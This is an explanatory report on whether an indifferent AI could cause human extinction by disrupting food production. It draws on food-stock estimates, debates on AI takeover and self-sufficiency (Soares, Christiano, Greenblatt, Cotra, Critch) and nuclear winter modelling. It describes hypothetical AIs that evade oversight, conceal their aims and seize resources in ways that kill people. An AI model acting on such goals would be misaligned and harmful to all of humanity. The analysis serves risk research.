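# Could an indifferent AI cause human extinction by ending food production?

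## What would turn a loss of food into extinction?

An indifferent AI neither values human survival nor needs people for its own aims. Some researchers worry that a powerful enough one could cause human extinction without being hostile to people, and one way it might do so is by disrupting the food supply. Almost everyone depends on a handful of crops that grow outdoors and reach them by truck, train and ship. To cause extinction, a failure of that system would have to kill everyone, not only billions of people. Most of the evidence on whether it could comes from research on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and emergency food, and very little of that research is about AI.

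A loss of food can cause disasters of several sizes. Famine is mass death from hunger in one region or among one people, and it still happens. The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, quoted in NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens*, counted 266 million people in 47 countries and territories with high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025. It confirmed famine in two places that year, mainly because of conflict and blocked aid. Yet world hunger had been falling. World Peace Foundation's *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous* (2025) cites United Nations estimates that 8.7% of the world's people were hungry in 2022 and 8.2% in 2024. Present-day famines strike people who cannot get food even though the world has enough.

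A global catastrophe is much larger, though it has no agreed lower limit. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the academic literature, gives two thresholds that other writers use: 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800, and the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Civilisational collapse is the lasting loss of large-scale government, industry and trade, though people may survive it. Extinction is the death of every human being. Much of the literature instead uses the term "existential risk", which covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so an estimate of existential risk is usually higher than an estimate of extinction risk alone would be.

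Hunger on a scale between regional famine and extinction has its own name. Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, define a global catastrophic food failure as a shortage that overwhelms what governments and companies can do about it and calls for extraordinary measures. It comes on quickly, lasts for several years, takes away 5–10% or more of the world's food supply and exceeds the normal means of coping. The possible causes on their list include:

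- an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, meaning years of weak sunlight after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact;
- extreme weather in several of the main growing regions at once;
- the collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe;
- a breakdown in trade and in supplies of fuel, fertiliser and machinery.

In a short summary of the article, Wescombe and colleagues also name AI among the causes.

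A loss of 5–10% is far smaller than extinction would require, but it is already at the limit of what the world has experienced in modern times. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) converts the harvests of 197 countries from 1961 to 2023 into calories and measures how far each year fell below its trend. World production fell more than 5% below trend only once, in 1988, when drought cut the United States harvest by 29% and the world's by just over 5.5%. On size alone, 1988 would just qualify as a catastrophic food failure, but the paper finds no shock since 1961 severe enough to use up the world's stocks.

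### Food supply and stocks

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) counts a person as fed if they get 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) a day. Crops provide more than 85% of the calories people eat, according to Jehn and colleagues. Maize, rice, wheat and soybeans together supply about 60% of the world's calories.

Farmers grow far more than people eat. Only 55% of crop calories reach people directly. Animals eat another 36%, and the last 9% goes into biofuel and other uses. Feeding crops to animals is a costly way to make food: García Martínez and colleagues put the price of one calorie of chicken at about eight calories of feed, and of one calorie of beef at more than thirty. If people ate all the crops themselves, the food available would rise by about 70%, enough for up to 4 billion more people. (The gain is smaller than the 45% share might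 suggest, because animals give back some of what they eat as meat, milk and eggs.)

The slack in the food supply is clearest in grain. In *Food Outlook* (2025), the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization forecast that the world would use 1,574 million tonnes of coarse grains (mostly maize, with barley, sorghum and a few others) in 2025/26. People would eat 234 million tonnes, animals would eat 927 million, and industry and other users would take 414 million. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 would have fed about 600 million people.

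A rough estimate of this cushion starts with the world cereal harvest, which FAO (2026) forecasts at 3,000 million tonnes for 2026. García Martínez and colleagues' figures for fuel maize imply about 3,500 kcal per kilogram. At that value, the harvest would provide roughly 3,600 kcal a day for each of 8 billion people. In principle, the world could lose about 40% of its cereals and all other food and still give everyone 2,100 kcal a day. In practice, some grain would spoil, some would be needed for seed, and the rest would have to reach people who could not pay for it. Governments redirected feed grain to people in both World Wars and during the Great Chinese Famine. To redirect grain used for fuel, they would first have to change biofuel laws in the United States and elsewhere that require fixed volumes of fuel however poor the harvest.

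How long could the world eat with no harvest at all? SANA's *الفاو* (2026), an Arabic news report on FAO's December forecast, puts world cereal stocks at the close of the 2027 seasons at a record 979.9 million tonnes. The sum is then short:

- food in store: 980 billion kg × 3,500 kcal ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ kcal
- daily need: 8 billion people × 2,100 kcal ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ kcal
- time until the stores are empty: about 200 days, or between six and seven months

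That assumes people eat every kilogram. If animals and ethanol plants kept taking their usual share, the same grain would last about four months, since FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts stocks at 32.4% of a year's total use. How long stocks last also depends on when production stops. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that wheat would run out in two to three months if production stopped when stocks were at their seasonal low and consumption stayed the same.

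Counting foods besides cereals raises the figure a little. In *The past and future of food stocks*, Laio, Ridolfi and D'Odorico (2016) reconstructed stocks of 92 foods from 1961 to 2011 and found an average of 510,000 kcal per person. They calculate that this would last about 175 days at the average consumption of 2,880 kcal a day; at 2,100 kcal it would last eight months. Jehn and colleagues cite the same paper for stocks of "just under a year", which is longer than the paper's own average. The true figure could still be higher than 175 days, because the data record only yearly changes in each stock, not its level. Laio and colleagues assumed that each country's stock of each food fell to zero in its lowest year, so their total leaves out any reserve that never ran out.

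A complete stop in food production is the extreme case. If farms, fisheries and other sources still supply a fraction *f* of what people need, a stock that would last *S* days on its own lasts *S* / (1 − *f*) days. A 200-day stock therefore lasts 400 days if production meets half of need, and about five and a half years if it meets 90%. Stocks add little in a long emergency. To feed everyone for five years with the same 200-day stock, production would have to cover about 89% of need, and for ten years about 95%.

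Stored food is also unevenly distributed, which world averages don't show. Laio and colleagues estimate that Africa had about 250,000 kcal in store per person in 2011, while Oceania had 2.4 million. At 2,100 kcal a day, those stores would last about four months in Africa and more than three years in Oceania.

### How many people would be left

With about 8 billion people alive, even extreme death rates leave large numbers behind.

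| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be worse than any in recorded history, but it would leave roughly as many people alive as now live in Germany. In each further row that adds a nine, nine-tenths of the previous row's survivors also die. Survivors would tend to be people who had land, food stores, fishing boats or weapons, or who lived on remote islands, so a cause that had killed 99% of the population might well kill a much smaller share of those who remained.

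Hunger also differs from poison or disease in that every death leaves more food for the living. If food production fell to 1% of present need, almost everyone would starve, but that production could support 80 million people for as long as it lasted. The 980 million tonnes of grain in storage would feed the whole world for 200 days, but could feed about 440 million people for ten years if it kept that long and they could keep control of it. If production stopped completely and everyone shared the stocks equally, everyone would run out of food at about the same time. Unequal sharing would kill more people early but make it more likely that someone was still alive when food production resumed.

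Calculations like these overstate the survivors' chances. Hungry people fight over food, eat their seed and breeding animals, and die of diseases they would have survived if well fed. A catastrophe could also cause extinction without killing everyone directly. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it must eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. How small a group can be and still recover is a question for population biology, but the table gives an idea of the range. A 99% catastrophe would leave about ten thousand times as many survivors as one that left a few thousand people.

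### What extinction by hunger would require

Four conditions would all have to hold.

1. **The loss is global.** Bad harvests are common, but they rarely coincide. Jehn and colleagues found that the worst year in each country's record cut its crops by 29% on average, and by 80% in Botswana. Some country lost more than 5% every single year. World production hardly moved, because good harvests elsewhere made up the difference. The cancelling has limits, since harvests in North America, Europe, China and India tend to rise and fall together, and these regions grow a great deal of the world's food.

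2. **The loss outlasts the stocks.** For the world as a whole that means something over half a year. For the best-supplied places it means several years, and longer still once their populations have shrunk.

3. **Substitutes fail.** García Martínez and colleagues use the term "resilient foods" for foods that could feed a large part of humanity, keep up production in a catastrophe, and expand before the stores are empty. That is the right standard for preventing famine. It is far too strict for preventing extinction. A substitute that could feed only one person in a thousand would hardly dent the death toll, and it would keep 8 million people alive.

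4. **The loss reaches isolated groups.** Some people live on remote islands, herd animals on poor land, or fish and forage for much of what they eat. A breakdown in trade that starves a city may barely touch them. To kill them, the cause has to destroy their own local food or reach them in some other way.

ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that, for all four conditions, people must also be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it adequately. If any condition is not met, some people survive, though the outcome may still be the worst event in human history.

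The four conditions are not independent. Darkness deep enough to stop crops on every continent would also hurt fisheries and pasture, and a war that destroyed ports and power stations would make substitutes harder to produce. Multiplying the four separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance that all four are met. It would also be wrong to treat evidence for the first condition as evidence for the rest. Most research on food catastrophes deals mainly with the first two conditions, because its purpose is to estimate or prevent mass starvation.

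### Where an AI comes in

An AI could be involved in three ways. It might attack the food supply on purpose because people were in the way of its goals. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around, but notes that many leading researchers consider extinction from this source highly unlikely. An AI might instead ruin farming as a side effect of its own projects, by using the land or changing the climate. ÓhÉigeartaigh's example of fatal indifference is large-scale modification of the Earth's environment. Or an AI might help trigger the kind of disaster that humans could cause without it. García Martínez and colleagues list AI as a risk factor for nuclear war. They also list it as a risk factor for global catastrophic infrastructure loss, the failure of electricity, fuel and industry over much of the world, and mention large-scale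 cybercrime and new biological weapons as reasons for concern.

Existing research applies much better to some of these possibilities than to others. If an AI helped to start a nuclear war, the smoke would behave as it would after any other nuclear war, so the published climate and crop models would apply unchanged. A deliberate attack on food is harder to judge from existing research, because studies of emergency food assume that nobody is trying to stop people from eating. If food production ended as a side effect of the AI's activities, there need not be an attacker, but the loss may be permanent.

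How long the cause lasts matters as much as who or what is behind it. Eruptions, impacts and nuclear wars are single shocks. The dust and smoke eventually leave the air, so survivors only have to last until harvests recover. Under a lasting pressure, stored food runs out, and survival depends on how much people can keep producing. If the pressure holds steady, even at a very severe level, the population should fall until there is enough food for those who remain, and it can stabilize there if enough people are left to reproduce. To cause extinction, the pressure would have to keep growing until people could produce nothing edible anywhere, or something would have to seek out the last groups and destroy their food sources. Natural disasters do neither, but an AI that stayed active and adapted to what survivors did might be able to do both.

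## Why would an AI that does not care about people interfere with their food?

Farming takes land, water and sunlight, and a powerful AI could have other uses for all of them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues from this that an AI wholly indifferent to people would end up killing them. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, and says that none of the argument is new. The argument is about death in general and barely mentions hunger. But people need far more land and sunlight to feed themselves than to house themselves, so an AI that kept taking over more of the Earth's surface would probably end their harvests long before it left them nowhere to live.

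### The argument from indifference

The argument depends first on the AI having open-ended aims, meaning that more resources would always let it achieve more. An AI that aimed to do as much computing as possible, or to send as many probes as it could to other stars, could always use another power station, whereas an AI whose only aim was to keep one building at 20°C would have little use for a second one.

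Aims like these consume energy, matter and land, and the AI would look for them first on Earth, where it would already be. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) mention that the AI could use the oceans to cool computers and the planet's matter to build spacecraft. Waiting would also lose the AI access to resources, because the universe is expanding and every year some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach.

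People live on resources that an AI could also use. Soares adds that living things are themselves a store of fuel. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone for years, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. If that is right, fuel is a poor reason to destroy a field. The AI would gain much more from the land and sunlight than from the crop, because a solar collector there would match the energy from burning it in about ten days and then keep producing.

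Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not need to choose between farmland and the rest of the solar system. It would take a field along with everything else if taking the field yielded more energy than it used. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would darken the Earth without touching the ground.

Finally, the AI has no reason to hold back. People leave many useful things alone because they like them or need them. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply once cars did their work. Horses that are no longer needed for work survive because some people enjoy having them around. Cows are safer for now because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. An AI with enough skill at rearranging matter could make itself better workers and trading partners than humans.

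Soares also gives a reason, unrelated to resources, why an AI might kill people. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Killing people might be easier than watching them forever.

Several of his critics accept the conclusion for an AI that really fits this description. They doubt that a real AI would fit it.

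### Having no stake in human survival

An AI has no stake in human survival if, leaving aside the resources people use up, none of its aims would go better with people alive than with people dead. Let *V* be what the AI gains, judged by its own aims, from people staying alive, and let *C* be what it gives up by leaving them enough to live on. *V* includes any value the AI places on people for their own sake and any use it has for them, minus the danger they pose to it. The AI spares people if *V* is greater than *C*. If it has no stake in their survival, *V* is zero or less, so it will not spare them if doing so means giving up anything at all.

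Indifference gives an AI less reason to harm people than hostility would. An indifferent AI has no reason to chase people across land it doesn't want. It would take their food only where the food, or the ground under it, was in its way.

Present AI systems depend on people to keep running, whatever they value. A post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes what would happen to a powerful AI if everyone died at once. Power stations would fail once parts broke and nobody replaced them. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, which spans the world and relies on a handful of key firms at each step. Much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without practising, and people would more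 easily notice an AI running its own chip factory than one lying about its aims.

The AI's reliance on people for chips protects them less than it may seem to, because the AI could do without them once it had enough robots, power and spare chips to build a chip factory before the old chips wore out. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument also assumes an AI with long-term goals, for which its own survival matters.

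An AI that depends on human labour has a practical reason to feed only the people it needs. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. In principle, an AI that controlled the food supply could feed those workers and let everyone else starve. The true number might be much higher, because the workers depend on many other people. Still, needing human workers would give an AI much more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent famine.

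### What would end the dependence

The milestone to watch for is what Cotra (2026) calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if all humans died. They would have to keep the power on and repair buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

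Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about robots' bodies. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts the hardware will be good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, which would leave people essential in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles all over the world. Cotra thinks robots are clumsy mostly because of poor software, which is improving fast.

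Figures published in 2026 partly support each of them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years before. Samsung plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Humanoid robots, which could in theory take over the remaining 1%, are still rare. The federation counted 7,000 sales to industrial and professional buyers in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), and many of those robots went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI models. But the market research firm International Data counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first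 half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026).

Robots' abilities are still modest. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* (2026) describes a Chinese car-parts factory where a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. Nobody there expects humanoids to handle welding or wiring for at least eight years. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid on an industrial line but keeps the robots for its own tests, and Elon Musk has told investors that reliability remains a central obstacle. Some robots already do work close to what an AI would need for its own upkeep, such as the robotic arms that plug memory cards into servers at a factory in Shanghai.

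Reuters quotes a Bank of America estimate that humanoid robot shipments will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, nearly doubling every year. If shipments did double every year and no robot ever wore out, the world would have more than 10 million humanoids in 2032 and more than 100 million in 2036. Lee says the scale that matters is 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra's ten-year timeline therefore requires only that the growth the bank forecasts continue, but this calculation ignores wear, which is Lee's main objection.

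Know-how could be the slower part. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-copying machines partly based on biology, though nobody has a good way to predict when that could happen.

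### The reply that sparing people is cheap

An AI that no longer needs anyone might still leave people alone because they use so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or a little under 2,100 kilocalories a day. For 8 billion people, that comes to about 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's total output.

Feeding people takes more energy if they grow their food outdoors, because the AI then has to leave the Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares put that sunlight at one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which is some 200,000 times the energy in the food itself. That is still a tiny share for an AI that can collect the Sun's whole output. The energy is easier to notice for an AI still confined to Earth, since the 800 gigawatts in the food alone equals more than a fifth of the electricity the world now generates.

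Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Soares that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the resources an AI could obtain. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting wild places and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. With so few resources at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would affect the outcome more than the resources would. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, but he thought Soares had explained poorly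 why it should be that high and not more like 1%.

Greenblatt (2025) makes much the same argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the research group Redwood Research. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. In the discussion below the post, he explains that the delay could be so short because the AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on.

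So an AI could spare people without sparing their farms. Greenblatt expects that leaving the Earth in good condition would take more resources than sheltering people, perhaps delaying the AI by a year, though the loss would still be around a billionth of the total. An AI with a very slight preference for human survival might therefore destroy the biosphere and feed people in shelters for as long as the preference lasted.

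Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would not do something just because it took few resources. Almost anyone could supply the nearest anthill with sugar for very little money, but almost nobody does. To use 800 gigawatts on people, the AI would have to want the result more than anything else it could do with that power. In the notation above, a small *C* gives the AI no reason to act when *V* is zero. They add that leaving sunlight for the Earth would take continuing effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap between the collectors would not stay in line with the planet by itself.

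Greenblatt agrees with them about an AI that has no motive, internal or external, to keep people alive. If such an AI held effectively all power, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Soares told Christiano that his own post dealt only with an AI that didn't care at all, and that whether an AI would care is a separate question. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then make a version it liked better and not preserve the original humans.

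The disagreement is therefore about how likely *V* is to be slightly above zero in a form that keeps actual people alive, and no experiment has settled this.

### How many people would die after a takeover?

Overall, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about 50% of people would die, averaged over the possible outcomes. He counts it as extinction if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He also counts some things short of dying as death, such as an AI rewriting someone's personality against their will. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

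Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, and he builds that part up as follows.

- He gives 85% to AIs having at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly themselves, or expect a reward from someone who does. That someone could be an alien civilisation, or a distant party whose wishes the AI can only predict, an arrangement that theorists call acausal trade.
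- He gives 20% to a small motive not being enough. The motive then exists and suffices in 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70%, of cases.
- He allows a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand. This lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15%.
- Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

After all that, he is left with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity. The other causes are smaller.

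| Cause | Chance that a high fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | no separate chance; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to slightly less than 25%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about half of humanity.

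The 25% estimate averages over AIs that care a little, AIs that expect a reward for sparing people, and AIs that are truly indifferent. Most of the chance of survival comes from the first two groups, so the estimate should not be applied to an indifferent AI. Greenblatt also became less optimistic later in the discussion, where he put the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people, for people's own sake, to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping them alive.

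Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. One commenter objects that an AI that cares slightly about people need not spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, so the AI would have to prefer the Earth to a galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of caring, in which the AI makes small sacrifices for people however much it has. He says that even people who are fairly utilitarian would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That is a fair description of people, but nobody knows whether training produces the same trait in an AI. Another commenter, on the original notes, put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%.

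Others think Greenblatt underrates killing as a means of taking over. They argue that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that mass death would simplify its plans. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, since violence provokes resistance. As his critics observe, the comparison is weak in one respect, because a general who seizes power usually wants a country to rule, and an AI might not.

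John Clark Levin considers an intermediate death toll unlikely. He argues that people who saw their environment collapsing would fight, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody and seldom kill about half the passengers. Across all the futures he considers, including those without an AI takeover, he gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like captivity, 8% to between 1% and 99% of people dying, and 63% to fewer than 1% dying. Given a takeover, his expected death toll is about 89% of people.

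Levin's point about resistance matters for food because starving people are dangerous in a way that well-fed people may not be. An AI that began by merely taking farmland could turn *V* from zero to negative. But this depends on how strong the AI is. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make itself almost perfectly safe from people, in which case it could ignore them.

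### When a small preference would not be enough

The claim that an AI would lose only a billionth of everything by sparing people assumes that the AI is patient. Suppose instead that it values things 10% less for each year it has to wait for them. If sparing people delayed it by a month, it would lose almost 1% of everything, around nine million times as much as a billionth. A faint liking for people would not outweigh that loss. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with humans in the meantime.

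Competition can make an AI rush even if it would otherwise be willing to wait. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every month and one paused for a month to protect farmland, it would end up half the size of the other. Together, the two would lose almost nothing from the delay, but the one that paused might lose everything. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of plain indifference. Very capable AIs might be good at agreeing to slow down together, but they might equally well agree to divide the Earth between themselves, with no share for people.

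*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition between companies causes the harm and no AI ever seizes power. Companies adopt software that does managers' work. Those that automate most make deals fastest, so the rest have to automate too or fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that regulators, who judge companies by what consumers pay, can't show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually the firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

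Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another, engineers. In a third, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All end the same way because the pressure to produce more remains, whichever firm or machine takes each step. Critch therefore doubts that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would be enough, and wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

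A weakness in the story is that shareholders need to eat, so a firm whose AI really served them would not give up the last farmland. Critch avoids this problem by supposing that the firms' true objectives are opaque products of training that once happened to reward good business. So the production web also requires AI that is indifferent to people, but spread across thousands of companies instead of in one system.

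The decline would be much slower than a war or an eruption, and people would have years to see the harvests shrink. In Critch's account they do notice, but by then the companies' facilities are well defended and also supply people's basic needs, so shutting them down could cut off the remaining food.

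## How would smoke darken and cool the Earth, and how certain is it?

The companies in Critch's story would take years to use up the world's farmland, but a nuclear war could ruin a growing season within weeks. Smoke from burning cities can rise above the rain and shade the whole planet, causing the darkening and cooling known as nuclear winter. Scientists largely agree on what a given amount of soot, the black part of smoke that absorbs sunlight, would do at that height, but they disagree about how much soot city fires would send there.

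### From burning cities to a dark sky

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites whatever will burn within sight of it, and the blast breaks open fuel tanks and pipelines and starts more fires in the wreckage. These fires can release far more energy than the bomb. *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the fires at Hiroshima released more than 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb did.

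Many fires burning close together can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises from the burning area and draws in wind from every side. Experience from the Second World War suggests that this requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at once, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. At Hiroshima the firestorm began to grow about 20 minutes after the explosion, reached full strength after two or three hours, and died down after about six hours. In stronger wind the fires may instead spread as a moving front, which Toon and colleagues expect would eventually burn about as much.

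As the column carries smoke upward, the air cools and its water vapour condenses into cloud, releasing heat that pushes the column higher. Rain from the cloud can wash some of the soot back down. Soot that remains in the troposphere, the lower layer where weather happens, lasts days or weeks before rain removes it, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above, can last for years.

Soot from a city fire can reach the stratosphere even if the fire itself doesn't lift it that high. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and the warm air rises, carrying the soot with it. Over India and Pakistan, the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 km, and Toon and colleagues assume that fires there would carry soot only to between 9 and 13.5 km, so sunlight would have to lift it the rest of the way. Researchers observed this kind of rise after forest fires in British Columbia in August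 2017, when smoke climbed from 12 km to more than 23 km in about two months. Those fires put only about 0.006 teragrams (Tg) of soot into the stratosphere, where 1 Tg is one million tonnes. This is good evidence that soot keeps rising once it is high up, but weaker evidence about city fires, which burn different fuel in a different way.

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, followed the soot from there in a climate model. In the simulation, it spread through most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and was drifting into the Southern Hemisphere after two. Some of it rose to about 80 km. No rain falls at such heights, so soot leaves only as the particles fall and as the air slowly sinks, especially over the Arctic in winter. The simulated particles also collided and stuck together, growing from about 0.1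 micrometres to more than 1 micrometre in the first two years, and then fell out faster.

### A war between the United States and Russia

Coupe and colleagues simulated a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the air over the two countries during one week in May, which they describe as close to the worst case. An older estimate was that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, exploding over urban areas, would produce 180 Tg, and earlier modellers rounded this down to 150 Tg to allow for more rain. Coupe and colleagues simulated 20 years with a newer climate model, WACCM4, and compared the results with a 2007 simulation on an older model, ModelE. Soot particles could grow in WACCM4, whereas they all stayed the same size in ModelE. The results below are from WACCM4.

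| Time after the war | Sunlight at the surface | Average global temperature | Rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 30–40% of normal | falling fast | about 30% below normal |
| One to two years | below 40% of normal | lowest, 9–10°C below normal | still falling |
| Three to four years | above 40% and rising | still close to its lowest | lowest, 58% below normal |
| Six to seven years | still below normal | about 6°C below normal and rising | rising sharply |

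The sky is darkest in the first year or so, but temperatures are lowest about two years after the war because the oceans lose heat slowly. Sunlight returns to normal after about ten years. The planet is still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before the war up to 15 years later, partly because sea ice has spread.

Inland, the drop was much larger than the global average. North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In the second summer, average temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the daily minimum rose above freezing only once in two years. The growing season, measured as the longest run of frost-free nights, shrank to fewer than 25 days everywhere in Russia and fewer than 50 days in most of Eastern Europe. In China, only the southeast stayed above freezing in summer. The Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven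 years.

The Southern Ocean cooled less than the continents, and rain increased in some deserts, including the Sahara and parts of Australia. The world as a whole kept about a third of its normal sunlight, though some polar regions received less than 5% of theirs in the first summer.

The soot would also damage the ozone layer. In the WACCM4 simulation, it heated the part of the stratosphere that holds most of the ozone by more than 100°C for about three years. That much heating destroys ozone and lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, though the simulation left out some of the chemistry needed to calculate how much.

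The two models differ mostly in timing. WACCM4 was 1 to 2°C colder than ModelE from the second year to the fifth, then recovered faster. The soot took 3.5 years to fall to about 37% of its starting amount in WACCM4 and 4.6 years in ModelE. After ten years, 19 Tg of soot was still in the air in ModelE, compared with less than 2 Tg in WACCM4. The models' agreement on the depth of the cold is reassuring about the climate part of the problem, but it isn't evidence about how much soot the fires would produce, because the modellers put 150 Tg into both.

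### A war between India and Pakistan

Toon and colleagues worked out a smaller case from the bottom up. They imagined a war in 2025 in which 150 weapons explode over Indian cities and 100 over Pakistani ones. This required both countries to expand their arsenals to 250 weapons each, from the 140 to 150 that each had in 2019. To find the soot from each explosion, the researchers multiplied a handful of numbers. For a 15-kiloton weapon over a district as crowded as the part of Hamburg that burned in the Second World War, their method gives:

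- people in the burned area: 13 km² × 20,000 per km² = 260,000
- fuel: 260,000 people × 11,000 kg each ≈ 2.9 million tonnes
- soot: 2% of the fuel ≈ 57,000 tonnes
- soot left after a fifth of it rains out ≈ 46,000 tonnes, or 0.046 Tg

Two hundred and fifty such fires would produce about 11 Tg. Toon and colleagues estimate 16 Tg because many of the targets they model are more crowded than wartime Hamburg. Their estimate rises to 27 Tg with 50-kiloton weapons and 37 Tg with 100-kiloton weapons.

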